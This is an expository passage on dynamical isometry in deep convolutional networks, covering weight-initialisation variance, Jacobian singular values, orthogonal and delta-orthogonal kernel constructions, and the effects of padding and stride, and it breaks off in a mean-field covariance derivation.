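# Dynamical isometry at initialisation in deep convolutional networks: what it guarantees about signals and when the random draw stops mattering

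## Signals, gradients and isometry in an untrained network

Some deep neural networks have dynamical isometry before training begins, meaning that a small change to the input, in any direction, produces a change of nearly the same size at the output, however many layers the network has. The term goes back to *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), a study of a simplified class of networks. Later researchers extended the idea to convolutional networks, the kind that processes images. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* (Xiao, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) used it to train a plain convolutional network of 10,000 layers.

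Before training, a program draws every weight in the network at random from a probability distribution, and training then adjusts the weights step by step. One question is whether signals remain usable as they pass through the untrained network, because layers that receive no usable signal cannot improve. Another is whether the particular weights drawn make any difference, or only the distribution they came from.

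### One layer and its derivative

The input to a convolutional layer is an array $x$ of size $n\times n\times d$: a grid of $n$ by $n$ positions with $d$ numbers, the channels, at each position. A colour photograph has three channels. The layer holds a set of kernels (also known as filters), each a small array $F$ of size $r\times r\times d$. In the notation of Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, the convolution of one kernel with the input is

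$$(F*x)_{uv}=\sum_{i,j,k}F_{ijk}\,x_{u-i,\,v-j,\,k},$$

where the position indices wrap around at the edges of the image. The same kernel slides over every position, and each kernel produces one output channel. The layer then applies an activation function $\phi$ to every number separately. Common choices are the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is $\max(0,z)$, and the hyperbolic tangent.

Convolution is linear in $x$, so a matrix $W$ can represent it: a large matrix in which the same few weights recur for every position in the image. With $b$ for a vector of constants, the biases, layer $l$ computes

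$$h^l=W^lx^{l-1}+b^l,\qquad x^l=\phi(h^l).$$

The sequence $x^0,x^1,\dots,x^L$ is the forward signal. Training also needs a backward signal, the gradient $\delta^l$ of the training error with respect to $h^l$. The chain rule gives $\delta^l=D^l(W^{l+1})^T\delta^{l+1}$, where $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix holding the slopes $\phi'(h^l_i)$. Backpropagation applies this formula repeatedly from the last layer to the first. The update to a weight is proportional to $\delta^l$ times the activation that the weight multiplies, so the weights of layer $l$ barely change if $\delta^l$ vanishes.

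The input-output Jacobian collects all these factors. It is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the input,

$$J=D^LW^L\,D^{L-1}W^{L-1}\cdots D^1W^1.$$

Multiplying by $J$ carries a small change in the input forward to the output, and multiplying by its transpose carries a gradient back. The singular values of $J$ determine how much either can grow or shrink. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular directions to perpendicular directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches them. The largest singular value is the most that the matrix can multiply any vector's length by, and in a square matrix the smallest is the least.

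### Keeping the average size of a signal

If every layer multiplies the length of a signal by the same factor $\beta$, then $L$ layers multiply it by $\beta^L$. Over 100 layers, $\beta=0.9$ shrinks the signal to about 0.00003 of its original length, while $\beta=1.1$ makes it nearly 14,000 times longer. A deep network therefore tolerates very little systematic error in the scale of its weights.

Practitioners long ignored this and drew weights from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, often 0.01. In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) calculated the effect of such weights on the VGG team's network with ten convolutional layers. The gradient propagated back from the tenth layer to the second is about 17,000 times smaller than it would be with properly scaled weights. The VGG team had reported trouble training networks with more than eight convolutional layers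 from this initialisation.

The remedy is to tie the variance of the weights to the size of the layer. In *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, Glorot and Bengio (2010) analysed a network whose activation functions stay in their nearly linear range. If a neuron adds up $n$ inputs with independent weights of mean zero, the variance of its output is $n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)$ times that of its inputs. Keeping the forward signal steady therefore requires $n_l\,\mathrm{Var}(w)=1$, where $n_l$ is the number of inputs to the layer. Keeping the gradient steady requires the same equation with the number of outputs, $n_{l+1}$. Both conditions hold only if the two numbers are equal, so they compromised on $\mathrm{Var}(w)=2/(n_l+n_{l+1})$. The heuristic in common use at the time, a uniform draw between $-1/\sqrt n$ and $1/\sqrt n$, gives $n\,\mathrm{Var}(w)=1/3$ and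 so cuts the variance of the gradient to a third at every layer. In their hyperbolic-tangent networks, the singular values of single layers averaged around 0.8 under the new scheme and 0.5 under the old.

ReLU changes the calculation because it sets half of a symmetric signal to zero. The mean square of its output is half the variance of its input, so He and colleagues set $\mathrm{Var}(w)=2/n$, where $n=k^2c$ for a $k\times k$ kernel over $c$ input channels. For a $3\times3$ kernel over 64 channels, that is a standard deviation of 0.059. The backward calculation uses output channels instead of input channels, but the choice hardly matters because the mismatches over a whole network cancel down to a single ratio of channel counts. Getting the scale right decides whether a very deep network trains at all, but does little for the accuracy of a shallower one. A 30-layer ReLU network converged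 with this initialisation and stalled completely with Glorot and Bengio's. At 22 layers, both converged. At 14 layers, the final error rates were 33.82% and 33.90%, a difference He and colleagues considered unimportant.

### The spread that an average conceals

Both schemes adjust one number per layer. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, write $\chi$ for the mean squared singular value of a single layer's factor $DW$. In a wide network with $L$ layers, the mean squared singular value of the whole Jacobian is $\chi^L$. Setting $\chi=1$ stops this mean from growing or decaying exponentially with depth, so a randomly chosen error vector keeps its norm on average, although any particular error vector may still grow enormously or shrink to almost nothing.

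A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose every layer multiplies lengths by 1.2 in one direction and by 0.748 in the perpendicular direction, with an independent random rotation between layers. The squares of these factors, 1.44 and 0.56, average one, so the expected squared length of any vector is the same at every depth. But each layer multiplies areas by $1.2\times0.748\approx0.898$, so 100 layers multiply them by about 0.00002. This is the product of the two singular values of the 100-layer matrix, so at least one of them must be below 0.005. The same argument works in any dimension, because positive numbers whose squares average one have a product below one unless they all equal one.

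A product of random Gaussian matrices stretches some directions far more than others. Suppose $L$ square matrices of size $N$ have independent Gaussian entries of variance $1/N$, the correct scale for a network without activation functions. For large $N$, Pennington and colleagues give the largest squared singular value of their product as $(L+1)^{L+1}/L^L$, which approaches $eL$, about 2.7 times the depth, as $L$ grows. In the same limit of large $N$, the squared singular values have variance $L$ and the smallest singular value is zero. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, as a rotation or reflection does. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so all its singular values equal one at any depth.

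| Matrices multiplied | Mean squared singular value | Largest singular value, Gaussian | Variance of squared singular values, Gaussian | Every singular value, orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 5.3 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 16.5 | 100 | 1 |

At depth 100 the Gaussian product still has a mean squared singular value of one, but only because a few large values offset many values near zero. This limits the directions available for training. *Activation function design for deep networks* (Murray, Abrol and Tanner, 2021) describes the backpropagated error as being squeezed into a smaller and smaller subspace, so that the early layers can change in only a few ways.

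Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli studied how initial weights affect learning in deep linear networks, which have weight matrices but no activation functions. Such a network can only represent a linear map, but gradient descent on its weights is nonlinear because they multiply one another. The researchers solved these learning dynamics exactly and found that the number of passes through the data needed for learning depended on depth with Gaussian initial weights but not with orthogonal ones. They called the condition behind this difference dynamical isometry, meaning that all singular values of the Jacobian are close to one. Earlier schemes had required only a suitable mean. The result did not carry over automatically to networks with activation functions. Pennington and colleagues noted four years later that replacing Gaussian weights with orthogonal ones had produced mixed results in those networks.

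According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), the end-to-end Jacobian can decay as a power of the depth even though the layer-wise mean approaches one. For example, if layer $l$ contributes a factor $1-1/l$, the factors tend to one, but their product from layer 2 to layer $L$ is $1/L$.

Small errors also compound across layers. If every singular value of every layer is within 1% of one, the singular values of a 100-layer product can be anywhere between 0.37 and 2.70. Exact isometry in each layer does guarantee isometry of the whole network, as *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) points out. But a network can be isometric without isometric layers, for example if one layer doubles its input and the next halves it. In a convolutional network, the relevant matrix is the large one that acts on the whole image, and making it orthogonal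 requires a specially built kernel.

### Norms, inner products and the Jacobian

"The network preserves the signal" can mean at least three things, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The weakest guarantee is that the network preserves the norm of an input on average. For a fixed input, the squared norm of the output, averaged over random draws of the weights, equals the squared norm of the input. Glorot's and He's initialisation schemes aim for this. The guarantee doesn't determine what happens in a single draw, and it applies to only one input at a time.

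Preserving the geometry of a set of inputs is a stronger condition than preserving their norms, because the network must also preserve the inner product $\langle x,y\rangle$ of each pair. Preserving both also preserves the distance between two inputs and their cosine similarity $\rho=\langle x,y\rangle/(\|x\|\|y\|)$, the cosine of the angle between them. This matters for classification because a network that maps images of a cat and a lorry to nearly the same point makes them hard to separate.

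Dynamical isometry, finally, is a statement about derivatives: at a given input, the Jacobian has all its singular values near one.

For a linear map $A$ that preserves the norm of every vector, these distinctions disappear. The reason is the polarisation identity, which expresses an inner product through norms alone:

$$\langle x,y\rangle=\tfrac14\left(\|x+y\|^2-\|x-y\|^2\right).$$

Since $A$ is linear and preserves norms, $Ax+Ay=A(x+y)$ has norm $\|x+y\|$, and $Ax-Ay$ has norm $\|x-y\|$. The polarisation identity then gives $\langle Ax,Ay\rangle=\langle x,y\rangle$. A linear map is its own Jacobian, so the Jacobian's singular values are all one as well. If $A$ instead changes every squared norm by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, the same argument shows that it changes the inner product of two unit vectors by at most $\varepsilon$.

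The proof depends on the words "every vector". Nachum and colleagues recall the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a sufficiently wide random Gaussian layer without an activation function very probably preserves the similarity of two inputs, provided the inputs were chosen before the weights were drawn. Yet a single wide square Gaussian matrix has singular values from zero to two, as the first row of the table implies. It shrinks vectors in some directions almost to zero, but the difference between two images chosen in advance is very unlikely to lie along one of those directions. A layer can therefore preserve the shape of a finite collection of images while being far from an isometry.

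### What a good Jacobian does not guarantee

The polarisation argument fails when the network has an activation function, because $\phi(x+y)$ generally differs from $\phi(x)+\phi(y)$. The absolute value gives a simple counterexample. Suppose each layer multiplies its input by an orthogonal matrix $W$, with no biases, and then takes the absolute value of every entry. The slope of $|z|$ is $1$ or $-1$ everywhere except at zero, so $D$ is a diagonal matrix of signs, which is orthogonal. The Jacobian is therefore a product of orthogonal matrices, and all its singular values are exactly one at almost every input and at any depth. The network also preserves the norm of every input exactly. But $|Wx|=|W(-x)|$, so the first layer sends $x$ and $-x$ to the same point, and no later layer can separate them.

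Absolute-value layers also bring together inputs that are not opposite. In very wide layers, where the entries of $Wx$ are close to Gaussian, two perpendicular inputs have a cosine similarity of $2/\pi\approx0.64$ after the first layer, 0.77 after the second and 0.84 after the third. Murray and colleagues use this activation function as an example of how perfect dynamical isometry can coexist with rapidly converging inputs and poor training, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) repeats the warning. Nachum and colleagues suggest that if a network collapses its inputs to a single line, its Jacobian must have singular values near zero. The absolute-value network collapses its inputs in this sense, but its singular values stay at one. It folds the input space like a sheet of paper, which preserves lengths along the sheet but puts points that were far apart on top of each other.

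What dynamical isometry does guarantee is local. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, whose subject is whether separate training runs arrive at the same internal representations, state it as follows. If all singular values of the Jacobian of $f$ lie within $\varepsilon<1$ of one, then $f$ is locally bi-Lipschitz: around each point $x$ there is a neighbourhood in which every $x'$ satisfies

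$$\frac1K\,\|x-x'\|\le\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le K\,\|x-x'\|,\qquad K=\frac{1+\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ the constant $K$ is about 1.22, so nearby distances change by at most 22% or so in either direction.

The lower bound holds only inside the neighbourhood, which may be tiny. In one absolute-value layer with 1,000 neurons and entries of typical size one, the guaranteed region around an input ends where an entry of $Wx$ could first change sign. This is on average at a distance of about 0.001, while the input has a norm of about 32. Outside the neighbourhood, the bound can fail even for a smooth map. For example, $t\mapsto(\cos t,\sin t)$ moves at speed one everywhere but returns to its starting point after $2\pi$.

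The lower bound also requires at least as many outputs as inputs, a condition that Nelson and colleagues' proposition omits. For example, the map that keeps the first of two coordinates and drops the second has a single singular value, equal to one, but sends $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ to the same point. Image classifiers fall far short of this condition. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 numbers, and a network that sorts such images into ten classes has ten outputs, so at every input there are at least 3,062 independent directions in which a small change has no first-order effect on the output. In their main theorem, Nelson and colleagues separately assume that the map is injective, meaning that no two inputs share an output, rather than relying on the Jacobian to keep different points apart.

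## Convolution kernels that preserve norms and inner products

The matrix $W$ of a convolutional layer preserves all norms and inner products when $W^TW=I$. Drawing a random orthogonal matrix is easy, but almost no orthogonal matrix is a convolution, because a small kernel has only a few weights, which repeat throughout $W$ and must together satisfy the whole condition.

### The matrix behind a convolution

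Take a one-dimensional image of three pixels with one channel, and a kernel with weights $a$, $b$ and $c$. If positions wrap around at the edges, the convolution multiplies the image by

$$\begin{pmatrix}a&c&b\\b&a&c\\c&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, a pattern that mathematicians call circulant. For an $n\times n$ image the matrix is a circulant arrangement of blocks that are themselves circulant. Now let the layer have $C$ input channels and $M$ output channels, and write $\alpha_{mc}$ for the $k\times k$ array of weights that links input channel $c$ to output channel $m$. Each such array has its own $n^2\times n^2$ matrix $B_{mc}$, and the whole layer is

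$$W=\begin{pmatrix}B_{11}&\cdots&B_{1C}\\ \vdots&&\vdots\\ B_{M1}&\cdots&B_{MC}\end{pmatrix}.$$

With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 32 by 32 image, $W$ is a 65,536 by 65,536 matrix. A $3\times3$ kernel determines all 4.3 billion of the matrix's entries with only 36,864 weights.

The repetition makes the singular values easy to find. When a convolution acts on a wave that runs across the image, the wave keeps its frequency and changes only in amplitude and phase. If there are several channels, a wave of frequency $(u,v)$ has one amplitude in each, and the layer multiplies this list of amplitudes by the $M\times C$ matrix

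$$\hat A(u,v)_{mc}=\sum_{p,q}\alpha_{mc}[p,q]\,e^{-2\pi i(up+vq)/n}.$$

Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved that the singular values of $W$ are those of these $n^2$ small matrices, pooled together. Their two-line Python program applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform to every $\alpha_{mc}$, then computes the singular values of one small matrix per frequency. In the example, 1,024 matrices of size $64\times64$ replace one of size $65{,}536\times65{,}536$. With $m$ channels in and out, the running time grows as $n^2m^2(m+\log n)$ instead of $n^6m^3$, which here is about a million times less, constants aside. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) replaces the fast Fourier transform with local Fourier analysis, whose running time grows linearly with the size of the problem.

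### The condition for isometry

At every frequency, an isometric layer must satisfy $\hat A(u,v)^*\hat A(u,v)=I$, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose. Qi, You and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition*, give the same requirement in terms of the weights. It uses the correlation of two arrays, which slides one over the other and sums the products:

$$(\alpha\star\beta)[i,j]=\sum_{p,q}\alpha[p,q]\,\beta[p+i,\,q+j].$$

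The layer is an isometry if and only if, for every pair of input channels $c$ and $c'$,

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_{mc}\star\alpha_{mc'}=\begin{cases}\delta&\text{if }c=c',\\0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\delta$ is one at displacement $(0,0)$ and zero at every other displacement. (On a wrap-around image, the "only if" needs a width of at least $2k-1$ pixels.) Each number on the left is the inner product of two columns of $W$, and a column of $W$ is the layer's response to a single lit pixel in a single channel. So the condition requires every lit pixel to produce a response of norm one, and the responses to different pixels or channels to be perpendicular.

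With one input channel and one output channel, this condition leaves almost no freedom. If a one-dimensional kernel has two or more nonzero weights, its correlation at the displacement between the leftmost and rightmost of them is the product of those two weights, which cannot be zero. The kernel must therefore have a single nonzero weight, equal to $1$ or $-1$, so it can only shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. Layers with more channels have more freedom because nonzero correlations from different output channels can cancel.

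A common shortcut is to flatten the kernel into a matrix with $M$ rows and $Ck^2$ columns and make its rows orthonormal. This fixes the correlations only at displacement zero. Qi and colleagues point out that this condition is necessary but not sufficient for the backward map to be an isometry. For example, the single-channel kernel $(1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2)$ meets the condition because its squared weights add up to one, but it multiplies a constant image by $\sqrt2$ and sends an image of alternating $1$ and $-1$ to zero.

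Gradients travel through $W^T$, the adjoint of the layer. It is an isometry under the mirror-image condition, in which the sum runs over input channels:

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}\alpha_{mc}\star\alpha_{m'c}=\begin{cases}\delta&\text{if }m=m',\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $M=C$, then $W$ is square and either condition implies the other. If $M\neq C$, they cannot both hold. A layer with fewer output than input channels maps a larger space into a smaller one, so it must send some nonzero signals to zero. A layer with more output than input channels can preserve every forward signal, but $W^T$ then maps gradients from the larger space back into the smaller one and must send some nonzero gradients to zero. An isometric layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels removes on average half the squared norm of a gradient that arrives from a random direction. The removed component corresponds to changes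 in the output that no change in the input could produce.

Rounding on a computer can violate the condition slightly, but small violations do limited harm. In *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2021) show that the sum of the squared differences between the two sides of the condition bounds how far every squared singular value can be from one, whatever the size of the image. In their example of a $3\times3$ kernel with 128 input channels, 128 output channels and a stride of two, a sum of one millionth keeps every singular value within about 2% of one.

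### Why independent Gaussian weights fail

The Fourier picture also shows why increasing the width does not make an ordinary random kernel isometric. Let $M=C$ and draw all the weights independently from a Gaussian with variance $1/(k^2C)$, the correct scale for a layer without an activation function. Each entry of $\hat A(u,v)$ is a sum of $k^2$ weights, each multiplied by a complex number of modulus one, so its mean squared modulus is $1/C$. Different entries of the same matrix involve different weights, so each of the $n^2$ small matrices has independent random entries.

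The Marchenko–Pastur law describes the singular values of large matrices of this kind. For square matrices, it gives them the density

$$\frac1\pi\sqrt{4-x^2},\qquad 0\le x\le2.$$

The mean squared singular value is one, as intended, but only 11% of the singular values lie within 0.1 of one. About 31% are below 0.5, and 6% are below 0.1. Adding channels makes a histogram of the singular values follow this curve more closely but does not narrow it. Using different numbers of input and output channels raises the lower end of the range above zero, but the spread remains wide. With twice as many outputs as inputs and the same mean square, the singular values range from 0.29 to 1.71.

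*Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. As the number of channels grows, each circulant block becomes a vanishing fraction of the matrix, so universality results from random matrix theory give the same limit as for a matrix with no repeated weights. Xiao and colleagues checked this on single random draws for one-dimensional images of 26 pixels with five-weight kernels, and the histogram approached that of a fully random matrix as they added channels. They concluded that a convolutional network with independent random weights cannot be dynamically isometric.

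### Building an orthogonal kernel from projections

Their alternative comes from the theory of wavelets, and its building block is a projection, a matrix $P$ with $P=P^2=P^T$. Such a matrix keeps the part of a vector that lies in some subspace and deletes the perpendicular part, which $I-P$ keeps instead. Consider a one-dimensional kernel with two taps, meaning two positions, each of which holds a matrix that acts on the channels. Put $P$ at one tap and $I-P$ at the other. If $x_i$ is the vector of channel values at pixel $i$, the output is

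$$y_i=Px_i+(I-P)x_{i-1}.$$

The kernel splits each pixel's vector $x_i$ into two perpendicular pieces, leaving $Px_i$ in place and moving $(I-P)x_i$ along by one pixel. The two terms in $y_i$ are therefore perpendicular, so $\|y_i\|^2=\|Px_i\|^2+\|(I-P)x_{i-1}\|^2$. With wrap-around, the sum over all pixels includes both pieces of every $x_i$ exactly once, so it equals the squared norm of the input.

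Two channels are enough for an example. Let

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.5\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad I-P=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

$P$ replaces both channel values with their mean, and $I-P$ keeps their deviations from it. The kernel acts on an image of three pixels as follows.

| Pixel | Input $x_i$ | $Px_i$ (stays) | $(I-P)x_i$ (moves on) | Output $y_i$ | $\lVert x_i\rVert^2$ | $\lVert y_i\rVert^2$ |
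|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | (1, −1) | (1, 5) | 20 | 26 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 4) | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | (2, 2) | 16 | 8 |
| Total | | | | | 38 | 38 |

The norm at each pixel changes, but the norm of the whole image does not. The convolution also preserves inner products. For example, a second image with $(1,0)$ at pixel 0 and zeros elsewhere has inner product 4 with the first. Its output is $(0.5,0.5)$, $(0.5,-0.5)$, $(0,0)$, and the inner product of the two outputs is also $3+1+0=4$.

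Input channel 1 reaches output channel 1 through the weights $(0.5,0.5)$ and output channel 2 through $(0.5,-0.5)$. Neither pair is isometric alone, but their correlations with themselves add up to the values the isometry condition requires. At displacement zero, each correlation is $0.5$, so they add up to one. At displacement one, they are $0.25$ and $-0.25$, so they cancel.

For a two-dimensional $k\times k$ kernel, Xiao and colleagues combine many such pieces using block convolution, written $\square$, which merges two kernels into one with the same effect as applying them in sequence. With $c_{in}\le c_{out}$ channels, the algorithm runs as follows.

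1. Start with a $1\times1$ kernel that holds the identity matrix of size $c_{out}$.
2. Draw two random projections $P$ and $Q$, and merge the current kernel with the $2\times2$ kernel

$$\begin{pmatrix}P\\I-P\end{pmatrix}\square\begin{pmatrix}Q&I-Q\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}PQ&P(I-Q)\\(I-P)Q&(I-P)(I-Q)\end{pmatrix}.$$

3. Repeat step 2 with fresh projections until it has run $k-1$ times. Each round makes the kernel one pixel wider and taller.
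4. Draw a random $c_{in}\times c_{out}$ matrix $H$ with orthonormal rows, and multiply the matrix at every tap by it.

The $2\times2$ kernel is a horizontal split-and-move followed by a vertical one. Each preserves norms, so their composition does too. $H$ embeds the input channels in the output channels without changing any length. The construction takes on the order of $(kc)^3$ operations for $c$ channels, which is negligible compared with training.

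To make a random projection, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, orthonormalise the columns of a matrix $R$ with half as many columns as rows and set $P=RR^T$. In one dimension, products of the pieces built from such projections give every orthogonal kernel, by a theorem of Kautsky and Turcajová from the wavelet literature, but Li and colleagues found two-dimensional orthogonal kernels that the construction misses. The orthogonal kernels also fall into disconnected families, partly because the rank of a projection cannot change gradually. One-dimensional orthogonal kernels with three taps and 64 channels form 258 such families. Both facts matter for a method that has to search among orthogonal kernels throughout training, since gradient steps cannot jump between families, whereas an initialisation needs only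 one orthogonal kernel.

### Kernels that use only the centre

The simplest orthogonal kernels, called delta-orthogonal, need no projections. Such a kernel is zero everywhere except at its spatial centre, where it holds a random matrix $H$ with orthonormal rows. The layer multiplies every pixel's channel vector by $H$, so the isometry condition reduces to orthogonality of $H$. Xiao and colleagues introduced this kernel because it lets signals of every spatial frequency travel through very deep networks.

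Qi and colleagues also tested the plain delta kernel, which has the identity matrix at its centre and involves no random draw. If the input and output channel counts are equal, the layer copies its input exactly. If they differ, the kernel has a one for each channel up to the smaller count, so the layer either appends empty channels or drops the surplus ones. They found that networks initialised with this kernel often trained better than those initialised with the delta-orthogonal kernel.

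With either kernel, no pixel influences its neighbours at initialisation, which is unusual for a convolutional network. The off-centre weights are zero, but their gradients generally are not, so training can begin to mix neighbouring pixels at the first step.

### Padding, stride and pooling

All these results assume images that wrap around, whereas most practical networks pad the image with zeros. With zero padding, nearly every orthogonal kernel stops preserving norms. For one input channel of a one-dimensional kernel with three taps, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the squared weights at each tap, summed over the output channels. A pixel in the middle of the image contributes to three output positions, so the squared norm of its response is $a+b+c$. The first pixel has no output position to its left and the last has none to its right, so their responses have squared norms $a+b$ and $b+c$. For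 the convolution to be an isometry, all three sums must equal one, so $a=c=0$.

Achour and colleagues prove more generally that when zero padding keeps the image the same size, every exactly orthogonal kernel is zero everywhere except its centre. Only delta and delta-orthogonal kernels are therefore exactly orthogonal. If the layer computes outputs only where the kernel fits inside the image, the first and last pixels each reach a single output, through opposite end taps of the kernel. Preserving norms would then require $a=1$ and $c=1$ as well as $a+b+c=1$, so a layer with at least as many output as input channels cannot be an isometry.

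Qi and colleagues state their condition for an image surrounded by zeros, where it guarantees isometry only if the layer also keeps the outputs that spill over the edge. Cropping those outputs can only reduce the norm, so the singular values of a zero-padded layer with an orthogonal kernel never exceed one, though some may be far below it. For example, a kernel that shifts the image sideways by one pixel meets the condition but pushes a whole column off the edge. How much this matters depends on the image size. For a $3\times3$ kernel, the affected border holds 2% of the pixels in a 224 by 224 image but 44% of those in an 8 by 8 one. Xiao and colleagues used the 8 by 8 size for their deepest stacks of layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

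The Fourier method has the same limitation because it computes the singular values of the wrap-around layer. Sedghi and colleagues treat these as approximations of the zero-padded layer's singular values. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) corrects the wrap-around values to estimate the singular values of a layer that does not wrap around, and *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) uses the wrap-around calculation to bound the largest zero-padded singular value.

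Stride is the number of pixels by which the kernel moves between outputs. A layer with stride $S$ has outputs at only one position in $S^2$, so it needs $M=CS^2$ output channels to be an isometry in both directions. Most networks double the channels when they halve the width and height, which gives $M=2C$ instead of the $4C$ needed. The layer then halves the number of values, and only the backward map can be an isometry. Achour and colleagues showed that if $M\le CS^2$, a $k\times k$ kernel that makes the backward map an isometry exists exactly when $M\le Ck^2$, meaning that each output position is computed from at least as many numbers as it produces. If $M\ge CS^2$, a kernel that makes the forward map an isometry exists exactly when $S\le k$, so that the layer skips no pixels. Of the 49,152 combinations of channel counts, kernel size and stride they considered, 44,924 allow an orthogonal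 kernel.

A common exception is the $1\times1$ kernel with stride 2 that doubles the channels in the shortcut paths of residual networks. Each output position has $2C$ values computed from only $C$ inputs, so the outputs span at most half of the available dimensions. Delta-orthogonal kernels have the same problem at any kernel size, because only their central entry is nonzero. They preserve norms and inner products exactly under zero padding, but not in layers that shrink the image. A typical network has only a few such layers, so the loss does not grow with depth.

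Pooling layers also shrink the image, and they have no weights that could compensate. Averaging over separate $2\times2$ squares sends three quarters of the input dimensions to zero, and its nonzero singular values are all $1/2$. Doubling its output would make the backward map an isometry. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each square, is not linear, but at a given input it copies one pixel in four. Its backward map therefore preserves the norm of the gradient and sends all of the gradient to the copied pixels.

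### Kernels that stay orthogonal during training

An orthogonal kernel stops being orthogonal when training changes its weights. Most constructions since 2019 aim to keep it orthogonal, mainly to defend classifiers against small malicious changes to an image. A network that never increases distances limits how much such a change can alter its output. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) sorts the methods by where they enforce the constraint. Some add a penalty to the training error, as Qi and colleagues do with their isometry condition. Others compute the kernel from unconstrained parameters, or use an update rule that keeps the matrix orthogonal at every step.

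In the Fourier picture, one can compute such a kernel by making the small matrix at each frequency orthogonal separately. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes a method by Trockman and Kolter that does this with the Cayley transform, which turns a matrix $A$ with $A^T=-A$ into the orthogonal matrix $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$. Because this method treats each frequency separately, the resulting kernel can be as large as the image, but constructions from projections keep it small.

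The most practical of these comes from Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*. They noticed that the flattening shortcut is exact when the kernel is as wide as the stride, because the patches it reads don't overlap. Merging such a kernel with one built from projections gives an orthogonal kernel of any size and stride for which one exists. Training a 34-layer network on 224 by 224 images took 13% longer than with ordinary convolutions at the largest batch size they tried, compared with 103% longer using Li and colleagues' original code. *LipSSD* (2026) builds an object detector from these layers. Boissin and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no complete description of orthogonal kernels in two dimensions.

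*Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) describes the software library that accompanies this work. The library checks its layers by computing their singular values, with tolerances between 0.0001 and 0.005 depending on the method. Across a stack of 100 layers, the strictest tolerance keeps the stack's singular values within about 1% of one, while the loosest allows them to range from 0.61 to 1.65.

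## Critical weight variance and the depth a signal can travel

An orthogonal kernel preserves the norm of a signal, but the activation function that follows generally changes it. The hyperbolic tangent, for example, shrinks every nonzero number towards zero, so the weights have to be slightly larger to compensate. How much larger depends on the size of the signal, which itself depends on the weights. Mean-field theory resolves this circularity by tracking only the variances and covariances of the activations, which stop depending on the particular random draw as the number of channels goes to infinity. *Deep Information Propagation* (Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues, 2016) used the theory to predict how deep a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives every input, can be and still be trainable. *Dynamical Isometry and a Mean Field Theory of CNNs* extends the theory to convolutional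 networks.

### The covariance between two pixels

Take a one-dimensional image with $n$ positions that wraps around, and layers with $C$ channels each. Before the activation function, channel $j$ of layer $l+1$ has the value

$$h_j^{l+1}(p)=b_j+\sum_{i=1}^{C}\sum_s w_{ij}(s)\,\phi\big(h_i^l(p+s)\big)$$

at position $p$, where $s$ runs over the positions in the kernel ($-1$, $0$ and $1$ for a three-wide one). The weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2v_s/C$, and the biases have variance $\sigma_b^2$. The numbers $v_s$ add up to one and say how the variance is spread over the kernel. An ordinary three-wide kernel has $v_s=1/3$ at each position. In this notation He's scheme is $\sigma_w^2=2$, and Glorot and Bengio's is $\sigma_w^2=1$ for equal channel counts.

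To find the covariance between positions $p$ and $p'$, multiply $h_j^{l+1}(p)$ by $h_j^{l+1}(p')$ and average over the new layer's weights and biases. The product of two different weights averages to zero, because they are independent and have mean zero. Only terms that contain the same weight twice remain, and they give

$$\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\sum_s v_s\,\frac1C\sum_{i=1}^{C}\phi\big(h_i^l(p+s)\big)\,\phi\big(h_i^l(p'+s)\big).$$

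As $C$ grows, the average over channels settles at its expected value. Each $h_j^{l+1}(p)$ is also a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it becomes Gaussian, and its covariances then describe it completely. The result is a recursion from one layer's covariances $\Sigma^l$ to the next:

$$\Sigma^{l+1}(p,p')=\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2\sum_s v_s\,\mathbb E\big[\phi(h(p+s))\,\phi(h(p'+s))\big],\qquad h\sim\mathcal N(0,\Sigma^l).$$

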